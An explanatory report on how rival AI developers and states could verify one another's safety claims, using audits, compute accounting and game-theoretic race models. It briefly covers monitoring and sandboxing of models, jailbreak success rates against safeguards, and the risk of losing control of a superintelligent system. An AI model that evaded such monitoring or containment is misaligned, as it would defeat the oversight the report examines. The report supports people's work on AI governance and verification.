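# Verifiable Claims About AI Systems Between Competing Developers and States

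## What is a verifiable claim, and why would competitors want one?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a verifiable claim is a statement about a system, or about how a developer builds it, that is precise enough for an outsider to test against evidence. Since 2020, researchers have proposed that rival AI companies and rival governments make such claims to one another. They have suggested checking these claims with methods such as outside audits, records of computing power and signed statements from computer chips. They hope that competitors who can check on each other will feel less pressure to cut corners on safety.

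OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, contains examples of claims to check. It reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own safety rules. Partly for this reason, OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%.

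A rival company that reads this announcement has to decide whether to believe that OpenAI tested the model seriously before release and that the monitoring is running. It then has to decide whether to pay for similar monitoring. If it pays and OpenAI was exaggerating, it has slowed itself down and helped a less careful competitor. The announcement alone cannot settle the matter, and outsiders have some reason to doubt the industry in general. Two researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Fortune that companies have often left safeguards off the models they run internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

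### Provers, verifiers and evidence

In this example, OpenAI is the prover, the party whose claim someone wants to check. The verifier is the party that checks the claim, which could be the rival or an auditor acting for the rival. Evidence is anything that makes the claim more or less likely to be true, such as test results, computer logs or chip purchase records.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) requires a verifiable claim to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible finding would count against it. It does not require mathematical proof. One promise it lists as typical of AI developers is to follow their own data usage rules, which an outsider could test with the rules and the logs. It is hard to think of a log that would refute another promise on the list, that "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests".

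Evidence usually needs an argument to connect it to a claim, so engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out claims, arguments and evidence separately in a document called a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help. The evidence might be that the model failed at fifty practice attacks. In the argument, the developer has to explain why those failures predict failure elsewhere. A rival could accept the test results and still reject the argument, perhaps because the practice attacks were too easy or the testers gave the model too little time. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI still treats safety cases for AI as a goal and admits that matching the rigor of aviation will be difficult.

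Verification also differs from openness. A developer could publish all its code, and a rival still could not tell whether the developer had used that code. An auditor bound to secrecy can confirm a claim while everyone else learns only the verdict. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a computational version in which the prover takes a program that both sides have inspected and runs it on its own private data. The verifier sees only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data.

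Harack points out that the verifier may have secrets too. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to answer them. The security company Gray Swan, which publishes safety results for new models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data.

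### Why a careful company might cut corners

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, tried to explain why companies that would prefer to be careful might not be. They start with a race in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if none had cut testing, but all of them have built riskier systems.

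Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is about pessimistic scenarios. It assumes that being first is very valuable, but some research on other industries finds that latecomers often do better. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive for drug companies, and they judged those pressures to be weaker in AI.

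Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the reason was that a pause has little point when everyone else is pressing ahead.

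In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company argued that a developer that holds back on its own can fall behind competitors, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Askell and colleagues describe the choice with a simple game. Each of two companies either keeps up an acceptable level of safety work ("cooperates") or does not ("defects"). They can go on competing in every other respect. Let *p* be the probability that a company gives to its rival cooperating. The company expects a payoff of *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. It does better to cooperate when

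*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five conditions make this more likely:

- High trust: each company is confident that the other will cooperate (*p* is high).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful (*a* is high).
- Low exposure: a company that is careful alone loses little (*b* is not too bad).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by cutting corners while its rival is careful (*c* is low).
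- Shared downside: both suffer if both cut corners (*d* is low).

With illustrative values of *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 3, a company should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so. Good evidence about the rival could raise its estimate above that threshold. If *c* is 12 instead, cheating a careful rival becomes the best outcome of all, and no value of *p* is high enough to justify cooperating. In a single round of the game, even perfect verification would not change the company's choice. Something else has to lower *c*, such as fines, liability or the prospect that the rival will find out and retaliate next time.

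### Conduct and standing

Information about a rival can affect more than a company's trust in it. Conduct information is evidence of what the rival does, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, while standing information is evidence of how capable the rival is and how far ahead or behind it is.

Askell and colleagues do not use these terms, but their paper gives reasons to care about both. They argue that information about a company's intentions and actions can make its rival trust it more. They also argue that a close contest makes cooperation harder, because each frontrunner has more to gain by cutting corners and expects the other to see this too. This is consistent with formal models of races. Their second argument is about the actual gap between companies, but a company can respond only to the gap it believes exists, so information about the gap also matters.

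OpenAI makes a conduct claim in *Managing frontier AI risk* when it says that it contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research. Anthropic would also be making a conduct claim if it said that, under its old policy, it had paused a training run because its safeguards were not ready.

OpenAI has decided to make a standing claim by publishing how its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, have changed over time. A score on the US government's new hacking tests would be another standing claim. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House settled on a voluntary framework for those tests in August 2026.

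The Astra announcement gives a rival both kinds of information. The rival learns that OpenAI looks for dangerous abilities before release and spends money on safeguards, which might persuade it to match those safeguards. It also learns that OpenAI has a model that may be exceptionally good at hacking, which might persuade it to hurry.

### Chips, training and training compute

Many proposals for checking claims concern computing power. Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that feeds it large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. The computing power for this usually comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialized for these calculations. Large projects use many chips at once in data centers.

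Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can include fractions. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, running at full speed for 100 days, performs about 8.6 × 10^21. Ten thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10^25. The count is less exact than it looks because developers mix high-precision and low-precision arithmetic, which place different demands on the hardware.

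Brundage and colleagues saw chips as a possible basis for AI arms control. An inspector can count and track chips, and each can do only a limited number of operations per second, whereas anyone can easily copy code, data and finished models. They called the idea exploratory and expected major practical difficulties.

### The 2020 report and its ten mechanisms

The report by Brundage and colleagues has 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google, Intel and several universities, and grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. By then more than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following its own. Critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues compare the situation with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technology and institutions and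 pay little attention to manufacturers' safety publicity. They wanted to help answer several questions, including whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners.

They recommended ten mechanisms, in three groups.

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A task force should study how to conduct and fund audits by independent bodies. |
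| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers should attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and share their methods. |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who find and report flaws. |
| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers should tell others more about cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should define what records safety-critical systems must keep. |
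| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how models work inside, with risk assessment and audits in mind. |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools that protect private data and measure them against common standards. |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips. |
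| Hardware | Precise compute measurement | At least one AI company should account in detail for the computing power behind one project. |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Governments should fund it so that researchers can test industry's claims. |

Some of these mechanisms would not convince a suspicious rival. A company can publish some incidents and withhold others, so the paper acknowledges that incident sharing needs something further to show that the record is complete. Combining mechanisms can be more convincing. For instance, an auditor with good compute records might notice that a company owns far more computing power than it reported using on a project, and ask what the rest was used for. Outside evaluation of models has grown since the paper was published, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found open questions about the science and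 independence of these evaluations.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" argues that verifiable claims would not be enough. Narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones, but people usually care more about the broad ones. For example, confirming a model's score on one safety test is easier than confirming that the model is safe. Even a claim that can be checked may go unchecked. And when a claim is false, the people it harms may lack the power to do anything about it.

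### What the claim is about, and who receives it

How hard a claim is to check depends a good deal on its subject. Once a model is on the market, a rival can often test claims about it without the developer's help. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, lists the chance of breaking through a model's chemical-weapons safeguards in one attempt as 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claims about a development process, such as that a company ran its tests on time or kept its safeguards on internally, are harder to check because the evidence is mostly in the company's own records. Claims about computing power, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, fall somewhere in between because a verifier can count chips but still has to find out what they were used for.

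The recipient also matters, because a rival company cannot compel disclosure, and too much voluntary disclosure to it may be illegal. Brundage and colleagues warn that competitors who exchange research plans or other sensitive information risk violating antitrust law, and that US courts have consistently refused to excuse anticompetitive behavior on safety grounds. Research plans are standing information, so the legal risk is greatest for the disclosures most likely to intensify a race.

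A regulator can have powers that a competitor lacks. Company safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but they have become a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI.

Rival states have no higher authority to appeal to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a state that is careful alone may still face the same hazards from other countries' systems, and have a weaker AI industry as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an arrangement in which developers submit safety cases to an international body, which approves or rejects them. Verifiers would have to check that each developer followed its safety case and that nobody was training a model without one. The technology for doing this discreetly is immature, so an agreement made in a hurry would probably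 need inspectors who read the developers' code. The inspectors would learn about the developers' conduct, and probably a fair amount about their competitive standing too.

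## When does checking a rival make restraint worthwhile?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange to introduce a model of why firms that would all prefer to stop may keep going.

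A company with the preference Hassabis described needs good evidence that its rivals are holding back. A company that would rather keep going while everyone else paused would take the same evidence only as a sign that this was a good time to cheat. Game theory has a standard game for each case.

### Two games

Two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint could mean finishing all the promised safety tests or keeping a training run below an agreed size. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

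In the assurance game, which some researchers call a trust dilemma, each side restrains itself if it is confident that the other will:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A prefers to restrain if B restrains (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both restrain and one where both race. Both companies prefer the first but can get stuck in the second.

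In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by racing whether B restrains (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

### How sure does a company have to be?

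In the assurance game, let *p* be A's probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint earns A an average of 4*p*, and racing earns it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so A needs to be at least two-thirds sure that B will restrain itself.

With the letters from the previous section's game, where *a* is the payoff if both are careful, *b* if A is careful alone, *c* if A cheats a careful rival and *d* if neither is careful, the threshold is

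(*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

Now suppose A thinks B is equally likely to restrain or race. This 50% chance of restraint is below two-thirds, so without a test A would race. But suppose an auditor first gives B a test that 95 out of 100 honest companies and 30 out of 100 cheats would pass. If B passes, the probability that it is honest rises to 95/125, or 76%, and A should restrain itself. If B fails, the probability falls to about 7%.

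This test is imperfect, but a pass is about three times as likely from an honest company as from a cheat, which is enough to make restraint worthwhile here. If cheats could pass 60% of the time, a pass would raise A's confidence only to 61%, and A would still race. With the original test, one pass is enough only if A starts out at least 39% confident. If A starts at 20%, it needs two passes from independent tests, so that a trick that beats one doesn't automatically beat the other.

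If B's behavior is already fixed, the test raises A's average payoff only from 2.5 to about 2.7, so it is worth little to A. A can gain more if B is making the same calculation about A. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful can end up with 2 each because neither trusts the other. Evidence about both companies could move them to 4 each, which gives each a reason to let the other check it.

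A promise would not be enough. A company that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back, so it would make the same promise as an honest company. A can therefore learn only from evidence that a company planning to cheat would find hard to produce.

### How soon must a check catch cheating?

In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence can matter only if the game continues, because B can then respond later to what A does now.

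Suppose the companies play the dilemma every month. Each restrains itself until it catches the other racing, and then races forever. The monthly payoff is *T* for cheating a careful rival, *R* for mutual restraint and *P* for mutual racing. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of one unit of payoff a month from now. It is below 1 if companies are impatient, or if the contest might end before next month.

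Permanent restraint is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). A company that cheats and is free of detection for *k* months gets *T* for those months and *P* afterward, which is worth [*T*(1 − *δ*^*k*) + *Pδ*^*k*]/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good when

*δ*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs in the table (*T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1), the right side is 1/2. If *δ* is 0.9, the two sides have to catch cheating within about six months, since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. If *δ* is 0.7, they have only one month. A company that expects the race to end soon has less to fear from later retaliation, so a slow check can fail to deter it even if the same check would work in a longer race.

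A check can make restraint worthwhile even if it might miss a cheat in any given month. If an inspector has a fixed chance of catching a cheat each month, the same reasoning shows that this chance must be at least (*T* − *R*)(1 − *δ*)/[*δ*(*R* − *P*)]. That minimum is 11% when *δ* is 0.9 and 43% when it is 0.7.

False alarms are a bigger problem here than in the one-off test. If both companies are honest and each takes the earlier test every month, one of them will fail after about ten months on average. Permanent retaliation would then end a successful agreement even though neither company had cheated. The companies could investigate a failed test before retaliating, but that would give a real cheat more time to get ahead.

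Detection lag is central to a second model, presented in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper was published after Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow capability development so that safety research could catch up. It models two firms whose profits grow with their capabilities. When the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. They can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety research does. In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag.

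The effect of the detection lag depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, because both firms do better racing together than pacing together. If the risk is high, pacing can last however long the lag is, because getting ahead of safety research is too dangerous to be worth the extra profit. In between, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough, because racing secretly becomes worthwhile beyond a certain lag. For example, if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. It keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing on finding out.

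Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag. A fast check allows restraint to last but does not lead the firms to begin it. In the model, both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so neither would gain by slowing down alone.

Faster detection can make restraint harder to start. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If each firm can quickly learn that the other has stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof before stopping itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. As detection gets faster, there is no longer an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and only endless racing remains. Restraint becomes possible again once the average detection delay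 falls to about a quarter of the level at which that equilibrium disappeared.

A plan for both firms to stop on the same date breaks down because each is tempted to let the date pass and check on the other first. Later, one firm can stop before the other because detection is fast enough that a willing rival would soon notice and stop too.

### When the prize is decisive

Retaliation works only if there is something left to compete for. Suppose a month of hidden racing gives A a probability *w* of winning a prize worth *V* and ending the contest for good. With *R* = 3 and *δ* = 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30. Cheating is worth at least *wV*, so if the prize is worth 100, A does better by cheating whenever *w* is above 30%. This is true even if an inspector is certain to catch A on the last day of the month, because B has no way to punish A if A has already won.

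The formula for the detection lag leads to the same conclusion. As *T* grows, (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) approaches 1, and the permitted lag approaches zero. If *T* is 50 instead of 5, the permitted lag falls from six months to about 12 days. If the prize is large enough, a check that reports cheating after the fact is useless. The companies would need a way to stop the hidden work before it began, or to make winning less valuable.

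Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found the same contrast between short and long races. In their model, developers compete over many rounds for a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. A developer that ignores safety works *s* times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but has a probability *p*r of a setback that wipes out its gains. If others discover in any round that it is being unsafe, it loses that round's benefit. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

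When the final prize dwarfs everything else, two safe developers each expect half of it. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and shares it with another unsafe one, in both cases *s* times sooner and with probability 1 − *p*r of avoiding a setback. Safe behavior then tends to spread only if

1/2 > (1 − *p*r)(*s* + *s*/2), or equivalently *p*r > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

This condition does not include the chance of being found out, because a developer who is caught loses only one round's benefit, which is tiny compared with the prize. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the risk of a setback has to exceed 78% before safety spreads. Yet when that risk is anywhere above 33%, developers as a group would be better off if everyone were safe. Adding developers who copy their rival's last move does not change either figure.

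In a long race, where the benefits along the way outweigh the prize, the spread of safe conduct depends heavily on the chance that unsafe conduct is discovered. With Han and colleagues' illustrative payoffs, safe conduct spreads even when there is no risk of a setback, if the chance of discovery in each round is above about 49%. With no chance of discovery, the risk of a setback would have to be about 64%.

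They also found that more monitoring can reduce welfare in long races with little risk, because it discourages fast innovation that would have been worthwhile. But they measure welfare as the average payoff to developers. This leaves out harm to everyone else, which is the main reason to worry about unsafe AI.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

The prisoner's dilemma naturally describes competition between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release to do more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Some people also see the contest between the United States and China this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against their view, which it sets out as a payoff table in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

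In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, is an assurance game. They start from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a few people enough power to threaten the winner's own political system. A state that took these risks seriously would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only because it expected others to.

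Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraint alone. The threshold formula then gives 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will also show restraint. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They add that the enormous data centers such a project would need would be hard to hide.

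Whether checking a rival makes restraint worthwhile depends heavily on how dangerous winning is. In one of the paper's examples, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it should go ahead. Leaving aside any benefits of winning, evidence that lowered the 20% estimate to below 10% would change the decision. But a government that saw only a 1% chance of losing control would need far stronger evidence about China to justify holding back. The two governments may also disagree about the danger, in which case one could be playing an assurance game while the other plays a prisoner's dilemma.

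Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the danger as a variable. In their model, two states choose once between pausing and racing. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, with a cost *C* to both states. *C* is a multiple of the value of winning safely, so if *C* is 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The model has four possible "worlds", depending on *C*, the gap between the states and the size of the winner's advantage. It does not include verification, but its payoffs imply where evidence of a rival's restraint could matter:

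| World | What the states do | Could evidence of restraint change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | No, neither state needs it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Yes |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | No, the laggard races because the leader has paused |
| Preemption | Both race | No, each would race against a paused rival |

If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability matter a lot, then the formulas put the Trust world between *C* = 1.6 and *C* = 8.9. Within this range, the confidence each state needs falls from about 79% when *C* is 2 to 48% when *C* is 3 and 20% when *C* is 5. Whether an imperfect check is good enough therefore depends on how bad each government thinks losing control would be.

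Roussel and colleagues think the room for a self-interested pause is limited but growing. They cite warnings from experts, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. These show more concern about AI but are weak evidence that any government considers losing control several times as bad as winning is good. Governments founded the institutes while continuing to compete.

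### When one company commits first

The games so far treat the two sides alike. A company might also hope to slow a race by binding itself first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance of "doom", which would hurt every firm regardless of who caused it.

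Adding firms to this race shifts resources from safety to speed. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris summary (2026) that a firm would still suffer in a catastrophe if it dropped out, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

According to the same summary, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety work and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. This runs against the common worry that rivals will take advantage of a cautious company. It also gives the cautious company a selfish reason to invite inspection, because if rivals do not believe it has slowed down, it does the extra safety work without getting the slower race.

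Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that commitment devices can help in some environments. A commitment also has to last, because a company that can quietly reverse its decision next month gives its rivals little reason to slow down today. Rivals would therefore need continuing evidence of the company's conduct.

### Conditional restraint in company policy

Some AI companies have made parts of their safety policies depend on what their rivals do, and Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed it to holding back if it lacked adequate safeguards, but with an exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US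 government to regulate.

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it made rivals' behavior more central to its policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It turned some of them into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, but it did not lower the safeguards it already had in place. It also promised to match competitors' more effective safeguards if it can implement them at similar cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

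One commenter in a LessWrong discussion titled *responsible scaling policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and objected that Anthropic could have said from the start that its commitment depended on others. The change is somewhat smaller than the commenter suggests, because the earlier policy already had an exception for lowering a safeguard in response to a reckless rival. But that exception is still different from promising a safeguard only if rivals adopt it too.

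To keep its promise to match better safeguards, Anthropic would need to know a lot about its rivals. For example, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in August 2026, and Anthropic would have to find out whether this monitoring catches more than its own and what a similar system would cost. OpenAI's public statements may not be enough to answer either question. A better safeguard would also not trigger the promise if the rival kept it secret.

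The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework does not specify what evidence would count as confirmation. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, so this provision may change.

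In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organizations across the field adopt similar ones. It did not say how many would have to do so, or how it would find out.

These conditions resemble a milder form of the retaliation in the repeated game. OpenAI would keep stronger safeguards than the offending company, so cheating would not lead to an all-out race. This limits the damage if OpenAI is wrong about its rival, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating. If retaliation leaves both sides with 2 a month instead of 1, while the other payoffs stay the same and *δ* is 0.9, they have to catch cheating within about three months instead of six.

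Rivals would also have trouble judging whether a company had used such a condition honestly. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard and blamed a competitor, other companies would need to see its evidence to know whether it was retaliating or using the competitor as an excuse. Without that evidence, they might treat OpenAI's response as the first breach and lower their own safeguards.

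## What happens when rivals learn how close they are?

OpenAI reported in 2026 that rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere had led it, within days, to launch its own effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids move. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites this as a documented case of an AI company responding to news of someone else's progress. The rumors contained information only about the other group's progress, so OpenAI could not learn from them how careful that group was being.

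A developer hurrying to build a dangerous system might skip tests. It therefore matters whether rivals take more or fewer risks when they know how close they are, and formal models of races produce both results.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

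A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so *μ* measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 10, a weak team can seldom overtake a strong one by dropping precautions, but if *μ* is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes full precautions.

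Armstrong and colleagues solve this race for three states of knowledge. The algebra is short when there are two teams.

**Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both teams face the same choice, so they pick the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. Its own AI is also more likely to fail, which matters only if it wins. It wins half the time, so this costs it *ε*/2. The gain and the cost balance at

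*s* = *μ*/(2*e*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* expects to win with probability *x*/*μ*. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by gambling. Suppose safety rises with capability at the rate *s*′. By lowering its safety by *ε*, a team overtakes rivals who are up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′) more capable than itself. Its gain is *εse*/[(1 − *s*′)*μ*] and its cost is *εx*/*μ*. These balance when *se* = *x*(1 − *s*′), and the solution is

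*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*),

again with a maximum of 1.

**When both teams know both capabilities**, only the gap Δ between them matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore has no reason to try if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader sets its safety to Δ/*e*, or to full safety if the gap is at least *e*. When the gap is smaller than *e*, the leader chooses less safety the closer its rival is.

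The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's average safety level. For two teams it comes out as follows:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Their own capability | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Both capabilities | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In the left column, the formula for complete ignorance gives *s* = 2/2 = 1, so both teams are fully safe. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is the better of two random draws. Its average capability is 2*μ*/3, or 4/3, and dividing by 1 + *e* gives an average safety level of 2/3. When everything is public, the leader can be fully safe if the gap is above 1, which happens a quarter of the time, but its average safety level is only 7/12.

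In the right column, ignorance gives *s* = 0.5. A team that knows only its own capability knows it is weak, since no team's capability can exceed 0.5, so it takes risks. The winner's average safety level is then (1/3)/1.5, or 0.22. With public information, the average gap is *μ*/3, or 1/6, and dividing by *e* gives an average safety level of 0.33. Teams are safer here when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because a team that knows it is clearly ahead can take some precautions.

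Ignorance is never worse than the alternatives in this model, but it is not a realistic option. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 on the grounds that AI researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was, whereas companies now test their own models constantly. Deciding whether to disclose therefore means choosing between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on *e* and *μ*. At *e* = 0.5, public knowledge is safer until *μ* reaches about 1.7 and more dangerous after that, while at *e* = 1 it is never safer.

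The difference in risk can be large when ability matters a lot. With private knowledge, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both teams have to be weak, whereas with public knowledge the teams only have to be close in ability, at any level. At *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with private knowledge and 9.7% with public knowledge.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, and *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 as before, the risk is 0.60 if the teams know nothing and about 0.67 in each of the other cases.

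### Adding luck

The highest score always wins in the Armstrong model, so the smallest lead is enough. Research is seldom that predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the model but add luck. Two states compete, and a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

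exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)].

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches Armstrong's original. Suppose one state leads by 0.1, for example by giving up a tenth of all possible precautions. Its chance of winning is 55% if *m* is 2, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20.

Under the same formula, disclosure can raise or lower risk, because states have a strong reason to cut precautions if they learn they are close but little reason if they learn they are far apart. If *m* = 6 and two states discover that they are level, either can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by giving up that tenth of its precautions. If they discover that one is ahead by 0.5, the same sacrifice raises the leader's chance by about 2 percentage points and the laggard's by less than 4.

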